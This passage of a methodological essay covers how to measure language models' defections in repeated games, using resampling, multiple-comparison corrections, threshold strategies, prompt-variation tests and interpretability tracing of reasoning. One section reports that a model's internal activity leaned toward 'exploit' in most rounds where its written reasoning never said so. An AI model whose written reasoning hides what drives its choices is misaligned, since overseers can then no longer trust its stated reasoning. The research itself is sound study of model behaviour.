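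A hundred games between two copies of a model count as 100 observations, even though they produce 200 rows of moves. If both copies play grim trigger, a stray defection by either ends cooperation for both, so the second row adds almost no information to the first. Any resampling should therefore keep the two rows from each game together.

Repeated replies to an identical prompt do not have this problem, as long as the service samples each reply afresh. In the games run by Pal and colleagues, GPT-5 defected in the last round six times. All six defections were replies to the same prompt, so they can count as six draws even though two came from the same game. The Wilson interval for six out of six is 61 to 100 per cent.

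### Other prompts and later versions

A researcher may want to know what a model does with one exact prompt, what it does with any prompt that describes the same game, or what the next version of the model will do. Running one prompt more times helps answer only the first question.

Miller separates the relevant sources of error. If a researcher uses n equivalent prompts and collects K replies to each, the variance of the average is

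(V + W/K) ÷ n

where V is the variance of the true rates across prompts and W is the average variance of a single reply around its prompt's true rate. Suppose the defection rate averages 30 per cent across equivalent prompts, with a standard deviation of 10 points. With 1,000 replies to one prompt, the standard error for prompts in general is still about 10 points. With 50 replies to each of 20 prompts, also 1,000 in all, it is 2.6 points. The coding experiment had the same limitation, since its power depended on its 36 tasks and more repetitions of each would not have raised it.

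Setting the temperature to zero removes the variation between replies to the same prompt, but it can increase the variation between prompts. In Miller's example, the probabilities of one-token answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their variance across questions is 1/12. At temperature zero, every probability becomes 0 or 1, and the variance triples to 1/4.

Real differences between prompts can be far larger than 10 points. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Quantal Response Equilibrium as a Measure of Strategic Sophistication*, tested several models on a game in which players may bluff about a private number. When they replaced the story in the prompt with a formal or minimal description, GPT-4o mini's bluffing rate rose from 8 to about 65 per cent, while Claude Haiku 4.5's did not change. With only ten games per condition, the size of the increase is uncertain, but it is too large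 to be due to chance alone.

Differences between versions can be just as large. In Affonso's cooperation games, GPT-4o Mini cooperated 50.3 per cent of the time, GPT-4.1 Mini 38.5 per cent and GPT-5 Mini 6.3 per cent. The interval for GPT-4o Mini, based on 439 games, was only about 3 points either way, far smaller than its 44-point gap from GPT-5 Mini. Cooperation rose across Google's Flash models, from 8.3 per cent for Gemini 2.0 to 28.5 for Gemini 2.5 and 56.8 for Gemini 3. Even a minor update could matter, as Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 56.2 per cent of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 35.7 per cent.

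These figures don't support a simple trend for each company. Affonso describes a 33-fold fall in cooperation at OpenAI, from 50.3 to 1.5 per cent, but the last figure belongs to GPT-5 Nano, a smaller model than GPT-4o Mini. The larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4 per cent of the time. Affonso also mistakenly warns that GPT-5 Mini defects 33 times as often as GPT-4o Mini, when defection rose from about 50 to 94 per cent, which is less than double.

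Cheap and expensive models also faced different opponents, which complicates comparisons between them. The cheaper models played one another as well as fixed strategies, while the most capable ones played only fixed strategies. Claude Haiku 4.5's opponents had cooperated in half of the previous rounds and Claude Opus 4.6's in 72 per cent. If Haiku had faced Opus's mix of opponents' moves and responded at the same rates, it would have cooperated about 51 per cent of the time instead of 37, closing nearly half the gap between the two models. However, Opus's own cooperation partly produced that mix, since strategies such as tit-for-tat return cooperation.

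### An audit of game-theoretic measures

The study by Pechon-Elkins and Chun is most useful for its check of its own first version, which summarised each model's play by a number, λ. In the formula they used, the probability of an action is proportional to e^(λ × expected payoff). At λ = 0 the model chooses at random, and as λ rises it more reliably chooses the action with the highest expected payoff.

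In their first version, the researchers treated every round as an independent draw. They acknowledged that learning within a game violates this assumption, which could push λ down and make its standard errors too small. In the corrected version, they resampled whole games 2,000 times. GPT-4o mini's λ in the bluffing game rose from 0.61 (interval 0.52 to 0.70) to 1.11 (interval 0.93 to 1.31).

The two intervals do not overlap, but the change cannot be attributed only to dropping the assumption that rounds are independent, because Pechon-Elkins and Chun also corrected which moves and actions the calculation included. The corrected version still treats moves as independent in one place, where it gives average cooperation in the last five rounds of the prisoner's dilemma as 89.5 per cent, with a standard error of 0.5 points. Each game contributes up to ten moves to that average, five from each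 player, so a correlation of 0.5 between moves in the same game would more than double the standard error.

The most serious mistake was a recording error, not sampling noise. In the first version, Kimi K2 was the only model with a λ clearly above zero in the prisoner's dilemma, at 1.10 with an interval of 1.00 to 1.20. The audit found that 78 per cent of its replies in that game were empty because it had used up its token allowance on hidden reasoning. The program had recorded every empty reply as a D. More games would only have narrowed the interval around a meaningless number, so researchers need to check the raw replies before they calculate an interval.

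The number of games was also small for comparing pairs of models. Pechon-Elkins and Chun calculated that detecting a gap of 50 points on the Elo scale, the rating system used in chess, would take 356 games per pair. At that gap, the better player wins about 57 per cent of the time. They ran 10 to 18 games per pair and relied on pooling each model's games against all its opponents, which gave the typical rating a standard error of 40 points. If the errors are independent, the difference between two such ratings has a standard error of about 57 points, so they were wrong to claim in the paper's first version that they could reliably detect gaps of just over 50.

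Claims about models in general need many models. The first version reported a strong negative correlation between two abilities across seven models. After the researchers removed the invalid data, only four models remained. Four models can be ranked in 24 ways, so the lowest p-value their permutation test could produce was 2/24, or 0.083, and no result could have been significant at the 5 per cent level.

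### The cost of searching

A researcher who looks through enough rounds, strategies and models will find a striking defection by chance. If ten independent tests each have a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 per cent.

Suppose a model plays 20 games of ten rounds each and always cooperates, except for a 5 per cent chance of a stray D in every round. The chance that three or more games have a D in round 8 is 8 per cent, but the chance that this happens in at least one of the ten rounds is 54 per cent. A cluster of Ds in some round is therefore more likely than not, and a researcher can easily think of a reason for it afterwards.

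The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With ten rounds, each round's test uses a level of 0.5 per cent instead of 5, so the chance of at least one false alarm is at most 10 × 0.5 = 5 per cent.

| Ds in one round, out of 20 games | Chance of at least this many in a given round | Significant for a round chosen in advance | Significant after searching ten rounds |
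|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.5% | No | No |
| 4 | 1.6% | Yes | No |
| 5 | 0.26% | Yes | Yes |

Holm's method is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 5 per cent divided by ten, the next with 5 per cent divided by nine, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. *evalci* offers this correction and applies it to every comparison, including those a researcher might leave out of the final paper.

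Ten rounds, five strategies and five models make 250 combinations. If there were no real effects, about 12 would still pass a test at the 5 per cent level. Even a much smaller set of comparisons can weaken a result. When Pal and colleagues told models to maximise their own points, GPT-5's cooperation after exploiting its opponent fell from 27 to 16 out of 50. On its own, that difference has a p-value of about 0.03. But the same instruction allowed 25 comparisons (five situations for each of five models), so a Bonferroni correction would require a p-value of 0.002 or less.

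Affonso focused on a few comparisons instead of testing every pair of models. Affonso describes these comparisons as pre-specified but also states that no directional hypotheses were registered in advance, so readers cannot verify that the comparisons were chosen beforehand. The largest differences, such as the 44 points between GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Mini, would remain significant after any reasonable correction for multiple comparisons.

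The simplest remedy is to resend the prompt for the suspicious round and count only the new replies. This is a single test, so it needs no correction for multiple comparisons.

### Run counts in published studies

The table gives the number of runs or replies in the smallest unit each study compared. By the earlier formula, n runs per condition can detect a difference as small as about 2/√n with 80 per cent power when both rates are near one half. This is a rough guide below about 20 runs. The last column gives the highest defection rate that would produce no defections at least 5 per cent of the time.

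All the figures assume that each run gives one yes-or-no observation and that the draws are independent. In Pal and colleagues' study, the figures apply at best to GPT-5, since the other models ran at temperature zero. Pooling conditions lets a study detect smaller differences, but only in the average over those conditions.

| Study and unit | Number | Smallest detectable difference | Highest rate consistent with no Ds |
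|---|---|---|---|
| Fontana and colleagues, games per model and opponent | 100 | 20 points | 3% |
| Pal and colleagues, replies per situation | 50 | 28 points | 6% |
| Foster, replies per version of the prompt | 40 | 32 points | 7% |
| Singh and colleagues, games per pairing | 20 | 45 points | 14% |
| Pechon-Elkins and Chun, games per pairing | 10–18 | 47–63 points | 15–26% |
| Affonso, cheaper models, games per opponent and type of game | 5 | 89 points | 45% |
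| Affonso, most capable models, games per opponent and type of game | 1 | None | 95% |
| Pal and colleagues, ten-round games per pairing | 1 | None | 95% |

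## Telling a deliberate defection from a chance one

Game A is a single run, but its ten moves can make one explanation more probable than another. The comparison uses the mixture model's likelihoods, again with a tremble probability ε of 0.05, so each move that differs from what a strategy prescribes makes the record 19 times less likely under that strategy.

### Comparing explanations of Game A

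A threshold strategy that switches to defection in round 8 prescribes all ten moves in Game A, so the likelihood of the game under that strategy is 0.95^10, or 0.60. Tit-for-tat would have cooperated in rounds 8 and 9, so both defections would have to be trembles, and the likelihood is 0.95^8 × 0.05^2, or 0.0017. The likelihood ratio is 19 × 19 = 361 to 1 in favor of the threshold strategy.

That ratio overstates the evidence for the threshold strategy, because the researcher picked round 8 after seeing the moves. Someone who expected a switch but had not yet seen the game would have to allow for one in any round from 2 to 10. The table gives the likelihood of Game A under each of these nine plans, relative to a switch in round 8.

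| Planned switch | Mismatches | Relative likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Round 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Round 7 or 9 | 1 | 0.053 each |
| Round 6 or 10 | 2 | 0.0028 each |
| Rounds 2 to 5 | 3 to 6 | below 0.0002 each |

The nine values add up to 1.111, an average of 0.1234. The fairer ratio is therefore 361 × 0.1234, or about 45 to 1, which is still strong evidence against tit-for-tat.

The either-player version of grim trigger fits much better, because only the D in round 8 departs from it. The threshold strategy is now favored by only 19 × 0.1234, or about 2.3 to 1. Not knowing the planned round lowers the threshold strategy's likelihood by a factor of about eight, and the stray draw lowers grim trigger's by a factor of 19, so the two effects nearly cancel.

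The exact figure depends on the assumptions. In the conditional form of the threshold strategy, where an earlier defection by either player also triggers the switch, the ratios are 47 to 1 and 2.5 to 1. The evidence favors the plain threshold over grim trigger by 5.7 to 1 if ε is 0.02, because stray draws are rarer, but by only 1.2 to 1 if ε is 0.10. A researcher's prior beliefs can easily outweigh ratios of this size. For example, someone who thought grim trigger was twice as common among language models as planned late switches would now consider the two about equally likely.

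One chance defection followed by persistent defection looks almost the same as a planned late switch. The persistence could come from grim trigger, or from the tendency Han and colleagues found in models to repeat their own last move. If strong enough, that tendency could turn one chance defection into three in a row.

### What further runs add

A second run against the same tit-for-tat opponent can distinguish a planned switch from grim trigger, which Game A alone could not do. The table shows the odds between the two strategies after both runs, using the conditional form of the threshold strategy and again averaging over the nine possible rounds.

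| Second run | Odds after both runs |
|---|---|
| First D in round 8 again, then only Ds | 40 to 1 for a planned switch |
| First D in round 4, then only Ds | 2.5 to 1 for a planned switch, as before |
| No D at all | 155 to 1 for grim trigger |

A third run with its first D in round 8 would raise the 40 to about 760. A run in which cooperation breaks down in round 4 would leave it unchanged, because a stray D makes both a conditional threshold player and a grim trigger player defect. At this tremble rate, about 70 per cent of runs reach round 8 with cooperation intact, and only those runs are informative.

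Over 100 runs, the two explanations predict very different patterns of first defections. A grim trigger player with a 5 per cent chance of a stray D never defects in about 60 runs. In the other 40, its first D can fall in any of the ten rounds, and it falls in round 8 in only three or four runs. A player who plans to switch in round 8 first defects there in about 66 runs and earlier in about 30. But a cluster of first defections in one round is not enough to show a plan, because stray defections can be much more common in one round than in others. The researcher also needs to know how often the model defects when it reaches that round.

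Some real models repeatedly switch in the same round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in just over half of Affonso's games in round 9 but in none in round 10, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's cooperation rate also fell to zero in round 10. Affonso suggests that these models build a reputation for cooperating in order to exploit it at the end. Their written reasoning fits this to some degree, since "trust" and "reputation" are frequent up to round 9 and "strategic" and "defect" are frequent in round 10. But a model that cooperated for nine rounds for some other reason, then noticed in round 10 that D now gave a higher payoff at no risk, would make the same moves and use much the same vocabulary.

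### Threshold strategies in games of known length

A planned switch is a more credible explanation for a defection if players are known to use such plans, as people are. Embrey and colleagues measured the share of players whose moves perfectly fitted a conditional threshold strategy. In every experiment with games of eight or more rounds, the share was below half in the first game. By the last game, it was above 75 per cent in all but one treatment and above 85 per cent in many.

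These percentages overstate how many people planned to defect, because cooperating in every round also counts as a threshold strategy, with the switch to defection set after the last round. The timing of defections is better evidence of planning. In the researchers' own eight-round games with mild payoffs, the most common round for cooperation to break down, excluding round 1, moved one round earlier for every ten games played, a shift that chance defections are unlikely to produce.

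Lists of candidate strategies for language models usually leave out threshold strategies. Anwar and Georgalos fitted six strategies, Fontana and colleagues scored eight, and Pal and colleagues matched their models to a set of named strategies, but none of these lists includes a threshold strategy. A player who always switches to defection in round 8 will therefore most likely be classified as a grim trigger player with a high tremble rate.

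The human evidence is a reason to put threshold strategies on the list, but it is a poor guide to how common they are among models. Even the most cooperative person in the study by Embrey and colleagues defected at least 15 times in the last ten games, so the researchers left always-cooperate out of their model of how people learn. Several language models, by contrast, have cooperated through entire ten-round games with an announced end. People also developed thresholds over 20 or 30 games in a row, whereas a model that starts each run from the same prompt has only what it learned in training.

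*SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing language models in social dilemmas, measures unravelling by the round in which a player first defects, recorded as 11 if the player never defects in a ten-round game. Between games, the agents see anonymous totals of past moves. The researchers test whether the round of first defection moves earlier and converges over successive games, as it does in people.

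Embrey and colleagues describe a weakness of this measure in human data. A player who plans to switch in round 5 but often defects early by mistake will have an average first defection before round 5. As the mistakes disappear, the average moves later, although the plan has not changed. They therefore compare the first defection with the round after the last cooperation, which are the same round for a threshold player. In Game A both are round 8. In Game B the first defection is in round 6 but the last cooperation is in round 10, so no threshold strategy fits without trembles. The comparison cannot separate a threshold strategy from grim trigger with a stray D, since neither goes back to C.

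### Tests that change the prompt

With a language model, the researcher can change the situation in which the defection occurred, besides collecting more runs. The table shows the move to expect in most replies under each of four explanations of the D in round 8. In each test, the prompt shows unbroken cooperation up to the round being tested.

| Explanation | Round 8 of 10, repeated | Round 8 of 20 | Round 18 of 20 | Round 8 of 10, C always pays more |
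|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stray draw | C | C | C | C |
| Habit of defecting from round 8 on | D | D | D | D |
| Habit of defecting in the last three rounds | D | C | D | D |
| Payoff-seeking plan | D | C | D | C |

The first test is to replay the exact prompt many times, because the other tests make little sense without it. If the model rarely plays D, the defection in Game A was a chance draw and there is no plan to explain. If the model plays D nearly every time, the defection is systematic, but it may still have a cause other than strategy.

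One possible cause of a repeated defection is the way moves are recorded. In the ten-round games of *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), the program records a defection whenever it cannot find a valid action in the reply after one retry. If the longer prompt in round 8 reliably produced a badly formatted answer, replays would show a systematic defection even though the model had never chosen D. Researchers can rule this out by reading a few raw replies.

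Misreading is harder to exclude. A model that mistakes round 8 for the last round, or mixes up the two columns of points, will defect in round 8 every time. The researcher can ask the model at the same point in the game, for example, how many rounds remain and what each move would earn. The researcher can also swap the letters for the two moves, since a model that prefers one letter will then switch from defecting to cooperating.

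Experimenters misdescribe games too. The first version of *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) compared models' cooperation with what backward induction predicts for a game with a known end. According to the revised version, the prompts never included when the game would end. Without that information, sustained cooperation is consistent with equilibrium play, and defection in the last rounds would not have been evidence that the models were reasoning backward from a known end.

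Varying the temperature is another way to check the replay. When a single token decides the move, if defection becomes rarer as the temperature falls, it was not the model's most probable move. The test is less informative when the model reasons before moving, and it cannot distinguish a habit from a plan at any temperature.

#### Moving the last round

If a model defects in round 8 of both a ten-round game and a twenty-round game, its defection doesn't depend on how near the end is. If it cooperates in round 8 of the longer game and defects from round 18, the announced length matters. The second result rules out chance sampling and a habit tied to the round number, and makes it unlikely that the model misread the round count. A smaller test of this kind gave a similar result for GPT-5, whose last-round defections disappeared when the prompt promised at least ten rounds instead of exactly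 ten.

The new length has to affect when the model defects as well as how much it cooperates overall. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested Qwen 2.5 models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters in a ten-round public goods game. In each round, each of four players received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pot, which returned 0.4 tokens to every player for each token in it. A player therefore lost 0.6 tokens for each token contributed, so a payoff-seeking player contributes nothing in the last round.

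The models cooperated more when the prompt gave a chance of continuing than when it gave a fixed end, but their cooperation did not drop when the prompt explicitly announced the last round. Teo concludes that the models retrieve a response suited to the type of game, rather than showing foresight by working backwards from its end. These are older models, and Gemini 3 Pro's abrupt drop in cooperation in round 10 shows that some later models do take the round into account.

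#### Changing what a defection earns

A model that always defects in the last three rounds may be repeating a familiar pattern, and changing the payoffs can reveal this. In the last column of the table, D earns 2 points against a cooperator instead of 5, and −1 against a defector instead of 1, so C earns more whatever the opponent does. A model that understands these payoffs and still defects in round 8 is not defecting to earn points.

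Smaller changes to the prompt can test what the plan depends on. Against tit-for-tat, the best way to finish after seven rounds of mutual cooperation is C, C, D, which earns 11 points, while the D, D, D of Game A earns 7. Switching in round 8 makes sense only if the model thinks the opponent is likely to defect from round 9 anyway. If the prompt states that the opponent copies the model's previous move, a payoff-seeking player should wait until round 10 to defect. If it states that the opponent's ten moves are already fixed, the same player should defect from the start, because the opponent can't retaliate.

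Pal and colleagues varied the payoff for defecting in their one-round prompts. A player earned 10 points for cooperating with a cooperator and 0 for cooperating with a defector. Defecting earned x points more in either case, with x ranging from 0 to 10. GPT-5 cooperated less as x rose and came close to the always-defect strategy at the top of the range. Claude Sonnet 4 used the Forgiver strategy at every value of x below 10, including 0, where defecting earned nothing extra.

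GPT-5 changed in the way that deliberate defection requires. Claude's lack of change is weaker evidence against deliberate defection, because Forgiver defects only after the opponent has exploited it, and a player might punish exploitation even at x = 0 to discourage more of it.

Researchers have also weakened retaliation by delaying it. In *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays* (2026), two agents cooperated less when messages took 5 or 10 seconds to arrive, and episodes of exploitation and counter-exploitation became common. The paper's explanation is that a delay removes the fear of immediate retaliation. To support this, it simulates a player that mostly plays tit-for-tat and otherwise defects with a probability proportional to the delay. With suitable settings, that player reproduces the agents' U-shaped pattern of cooperation. But a simulation with two adjustable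 numbers could fit that pattern even if the explanation is wrong, and a delay also changes which moves an agent has seen when it decides. A prompt that rules out retaliation would be a cleaner test.

### A skipped payment in the last round

An experiment with a different game shows how two models can both skip the last payment, one regardless of the consequences and the other mostly when its payment is not needed. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) gave six players 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player paid 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. If the pool ended below 120, all players lost their remaining units with a probability given in the prompt. The players reach this target exactly if each pays 2 units every round.

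In this game, paying nothing in round 10 is the equivalent of a last-round defection. Huynh and colleagues divided these decisions by the state of the pool after round 9. At 108 units, all six players have to pay 2 to reach the target. Between 110 and 118, the group can reach the target without the player's payment if the other five pay 2 each. The table gives the percentage of decisions in which each model paid nothing.

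| Model | Own payment needed | Others' payments could suffice | Target already reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9 | 13 | 92 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0 | 9 | 94 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2 | 53 | 100 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93 | 93 | 80 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Qwen's skipped payment is highly systematic. Sampling noise is not the cause, since Qwen's average total barely changed at temperature zero. The round number seems to trigger the skip, because Qwen skipped just as often when its payment was needed, and in rounds 7 to 9 it almost never stopped paying, even when the pool was already full.

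The habit could cost Qwen most of its expected payoff. With five partners programmed to pay 2 every round, Qwen usually paid 2 in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the tenth, so the group missed the target by 2 units. Missing it carried a 90 per cent risk of losing everything. Paying in the tenth round would have left Qwen with 20 units for certain, while skipping left it with 22 units one time in ten and nothing otherwise, an average of 2.2.

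GPT-5.6 Luna skipped when others could cover for it and almost never when they could not. That is much closer to a deliberate defection than to a chance one, although skipping did not always help. When six copies of Luna entered round 10 ahead of schedule, too many skipped, and they reached the target in 27 per cent of 26 games. When they were exactly on schedule, they reached it in 92 per cent of 99 games.

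These figures come from situations that arose during play, so the histories that led to a pool of 108 differ from those that led to 114 in more than the total. Luna may have been responding to another difference, such as a partner who had paid 4. Editing one payment in an otherwise identical history would settle this. Luna's 53 per cent is also an average over many histories, so Luna may nearly always skip after some and hardly ever after others.

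Grok kept paying into the pool after it was full. This could be pointless generosity, but the prompt did not display the running total, and Huynh and colleagues note that arithmetic errors may explain some of these payments. Showing the total in the prompt would separate the two explanations.

### Reading the reasoning along with the moves

The tests so far use only the model's prompts and moves. With an open-weight model, a researcher can also examine its internal representations as it chooses a move. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) did this in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, using a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek. The model played 250 games of thirty rounds, 50 against each of five opponents: always-cooperate, always-defect, tit-for-tat, grim trigger and a random player. The prompt showed at most the last ten rounds and gave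 a 70 per cent chance that the game would continue after the current round.

The researchers split the model's reasoning in each round into sentences. After each sentence, they cut the reasoning off and used two multiple-choice questions to ask the model which type of opponent it faced and which move it would make. They read the probabilities of the possible answers directly from the model. This gave them two curves for each round, one for the model's belief about its opponent and one for its probability of defecting.

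Their example of a complete game looks like a longer version of Game A. Against an opponent that always cooperates, the model cooperated for seven rounds, defected in round 8 and kept defecting for the remaining 22. Judging from the moves alone, the model could have changed its plan, or it could have been playing the either-player version of grim trigger and set it off with a chance defection of its own.

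A trace from round 14 of a game against the same type of opponent suggests that the model changed its plan. The model spent its first ten sentences repeating the prompt and leaned towards cooperation. It then went through the history several times, and about halfway through the trace it concluded that the opponent had cooperated regardless of the model's own moves. Within about five more sentences, its probability of defecting rose sharply and stayed high. A model that was merely repeating its last move would not need to identify the opponent first. Still, because the trace comes from round 14, it is better evidence of why the model kept defecting than of why it started.

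The same order appeared across the 250 games. Tirapongprasert and colleagues tested whether changes in one curve helped predict later changes in the other, and for all five opponents belief predicted action better than action predicted belief. Against always-cooperate, the belief typically settled 40 per cent of the way through the reasoning, and the choice of move at 98 per cent. They also deleted single sentences and measured how the model's later predictions changed, which is more direct evidence that the text affects the answer.

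The prompt may account for part of this order, since its instructions were to consider first what the opponent was likely to do and then which action served the model's long-run interest. Reversing the two instructions would show how much of the pattern comes from the model rather than the prompt.

A defection that follows from a belief can still be a bad move. After reasoning, the average probability the model gave the best move rose from 27 to 83 per cent against always-cooperate, but fell from 71 to 35 per cent against tit-for-tat, where cooperation is best. As mutual defections piled up in the visible history, the model increasingly mistook tit-for-tat for always-defect. In nearly 95 per cent of the rounds where it settled on the wrong opponent, it had identified the right one earlier in its reasoning and then abandoned it. Such a defection can recur reliably and follow from the model's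 reasoning, yet rest on a misreading of the history that the moves alone would not reveal.

The written reasoning was incomplete too. Tirapongprasert and colleagues used a technique that estimates, from the model's internal activity, which words it is inclined to produce later. Words such as "exploit" and "exploited" often appeared among the twenty likeliest candidates, and in 74 per cent of the rounds where they did, the written reasoning never used them. This suggests that the idea of exploitation may have played a part even when the written reasoning doesn't mention it, though a word's presence among the candidates does not establish a motive.

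Tirapongprasert and colleagues acknowledge that it is uncertain how much of this carries over to larger models. A stronger model may recognise tit-for-tat easily, which would remove the most striking failure. It may also choose a move before it writes anything, in which case the belief it writes down would no longer precede its decision. The method needs access to the model's internal probabilities, so outsiders cannot repeat it on the leading commercial models, some of which show only summaries of their reasoning. The games also had no announced last round, so the study does not address planned endgame defections.

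### Habits and aims

Even if a model defects in the last three rounds however long the game is, it may have learned a habit and have no aim. Textbooks and papers on the repeated prisoner's dilemma often describe defection near the end, and a model trained on them may reproduce the pattern whenever a prompt resembles them. Qwen's skipped payment shows that a model can have a very stable habit that lowers its own payoff, and another habit might happen to raise it.

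The usual view is that behaviour can show, at most, that a player is sensitive to consequences, whether the player is a person or a machine. A sufficiently detailed habit could also explain any finite set of responses, but it would have to become more elaborate with every test the model passes, and researchers can choose tests that the training text is unlikely to cover. Suppose the prompt states that points count triple in round 4 and that the opponent plays tit-for-tat. Playing D in round 4 and returning to C in round 5 earns 15 + 0 points, compared with 9 + 3 for cooperating in both rounds. A payoff-seeking player would therefore defect once in round 4, a move not recommended in any standard account of the endgame.

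This answer is convincing as long as researchers claim only what they have tested. A model that responds to the announced length but not to the payoffs meets only part of the definition of deliberate defection, so researchers should report which changes the model responded to and which it did not. Habits and aims also overlap. The people studied by Embrey and colleagues learned their thresholds through practice, and by the thirtieth game many may have switched to defection by habit, but they had formed that habit in response to the payoffs in earlier games.

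A failed test is also ambiguous, because a model may understand the consequences but not be trying to earn points. In the experiment by Huynh and colleagues, four of the five models paid roughly half their units or more even when the risk of loss was zero and paying could not benefit anyone. The standard prompt did not include a goal. With neutral wording alone, Claude Haiku paid an average of 18.0 units at zero risk. Adding a sentence that only the player's own cash mattered lowered that average to 0.3. The same addition lowered Gemini's average from 19.9 to 1.4, but Grok's only from 39.8 to 36.7.

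Most of the models did not adjust their payments to the risk even when the prompt stated the goal. Claude and Gemini still paid about 20 units whether the risk was 10 or 90 per cent, although they had mostly identified the plan with the higher average payoff at each level when asked separately under the standard prompt. Only Luna changed substantially, paying 7.7 units at low risk and 20.1 at high risk. A very cautious player might pay 20 at both levels to avoid any chance of losing everything, so even with the goal stated, the unchanged payments could come from habit or from an aim other than the highest average payoff.
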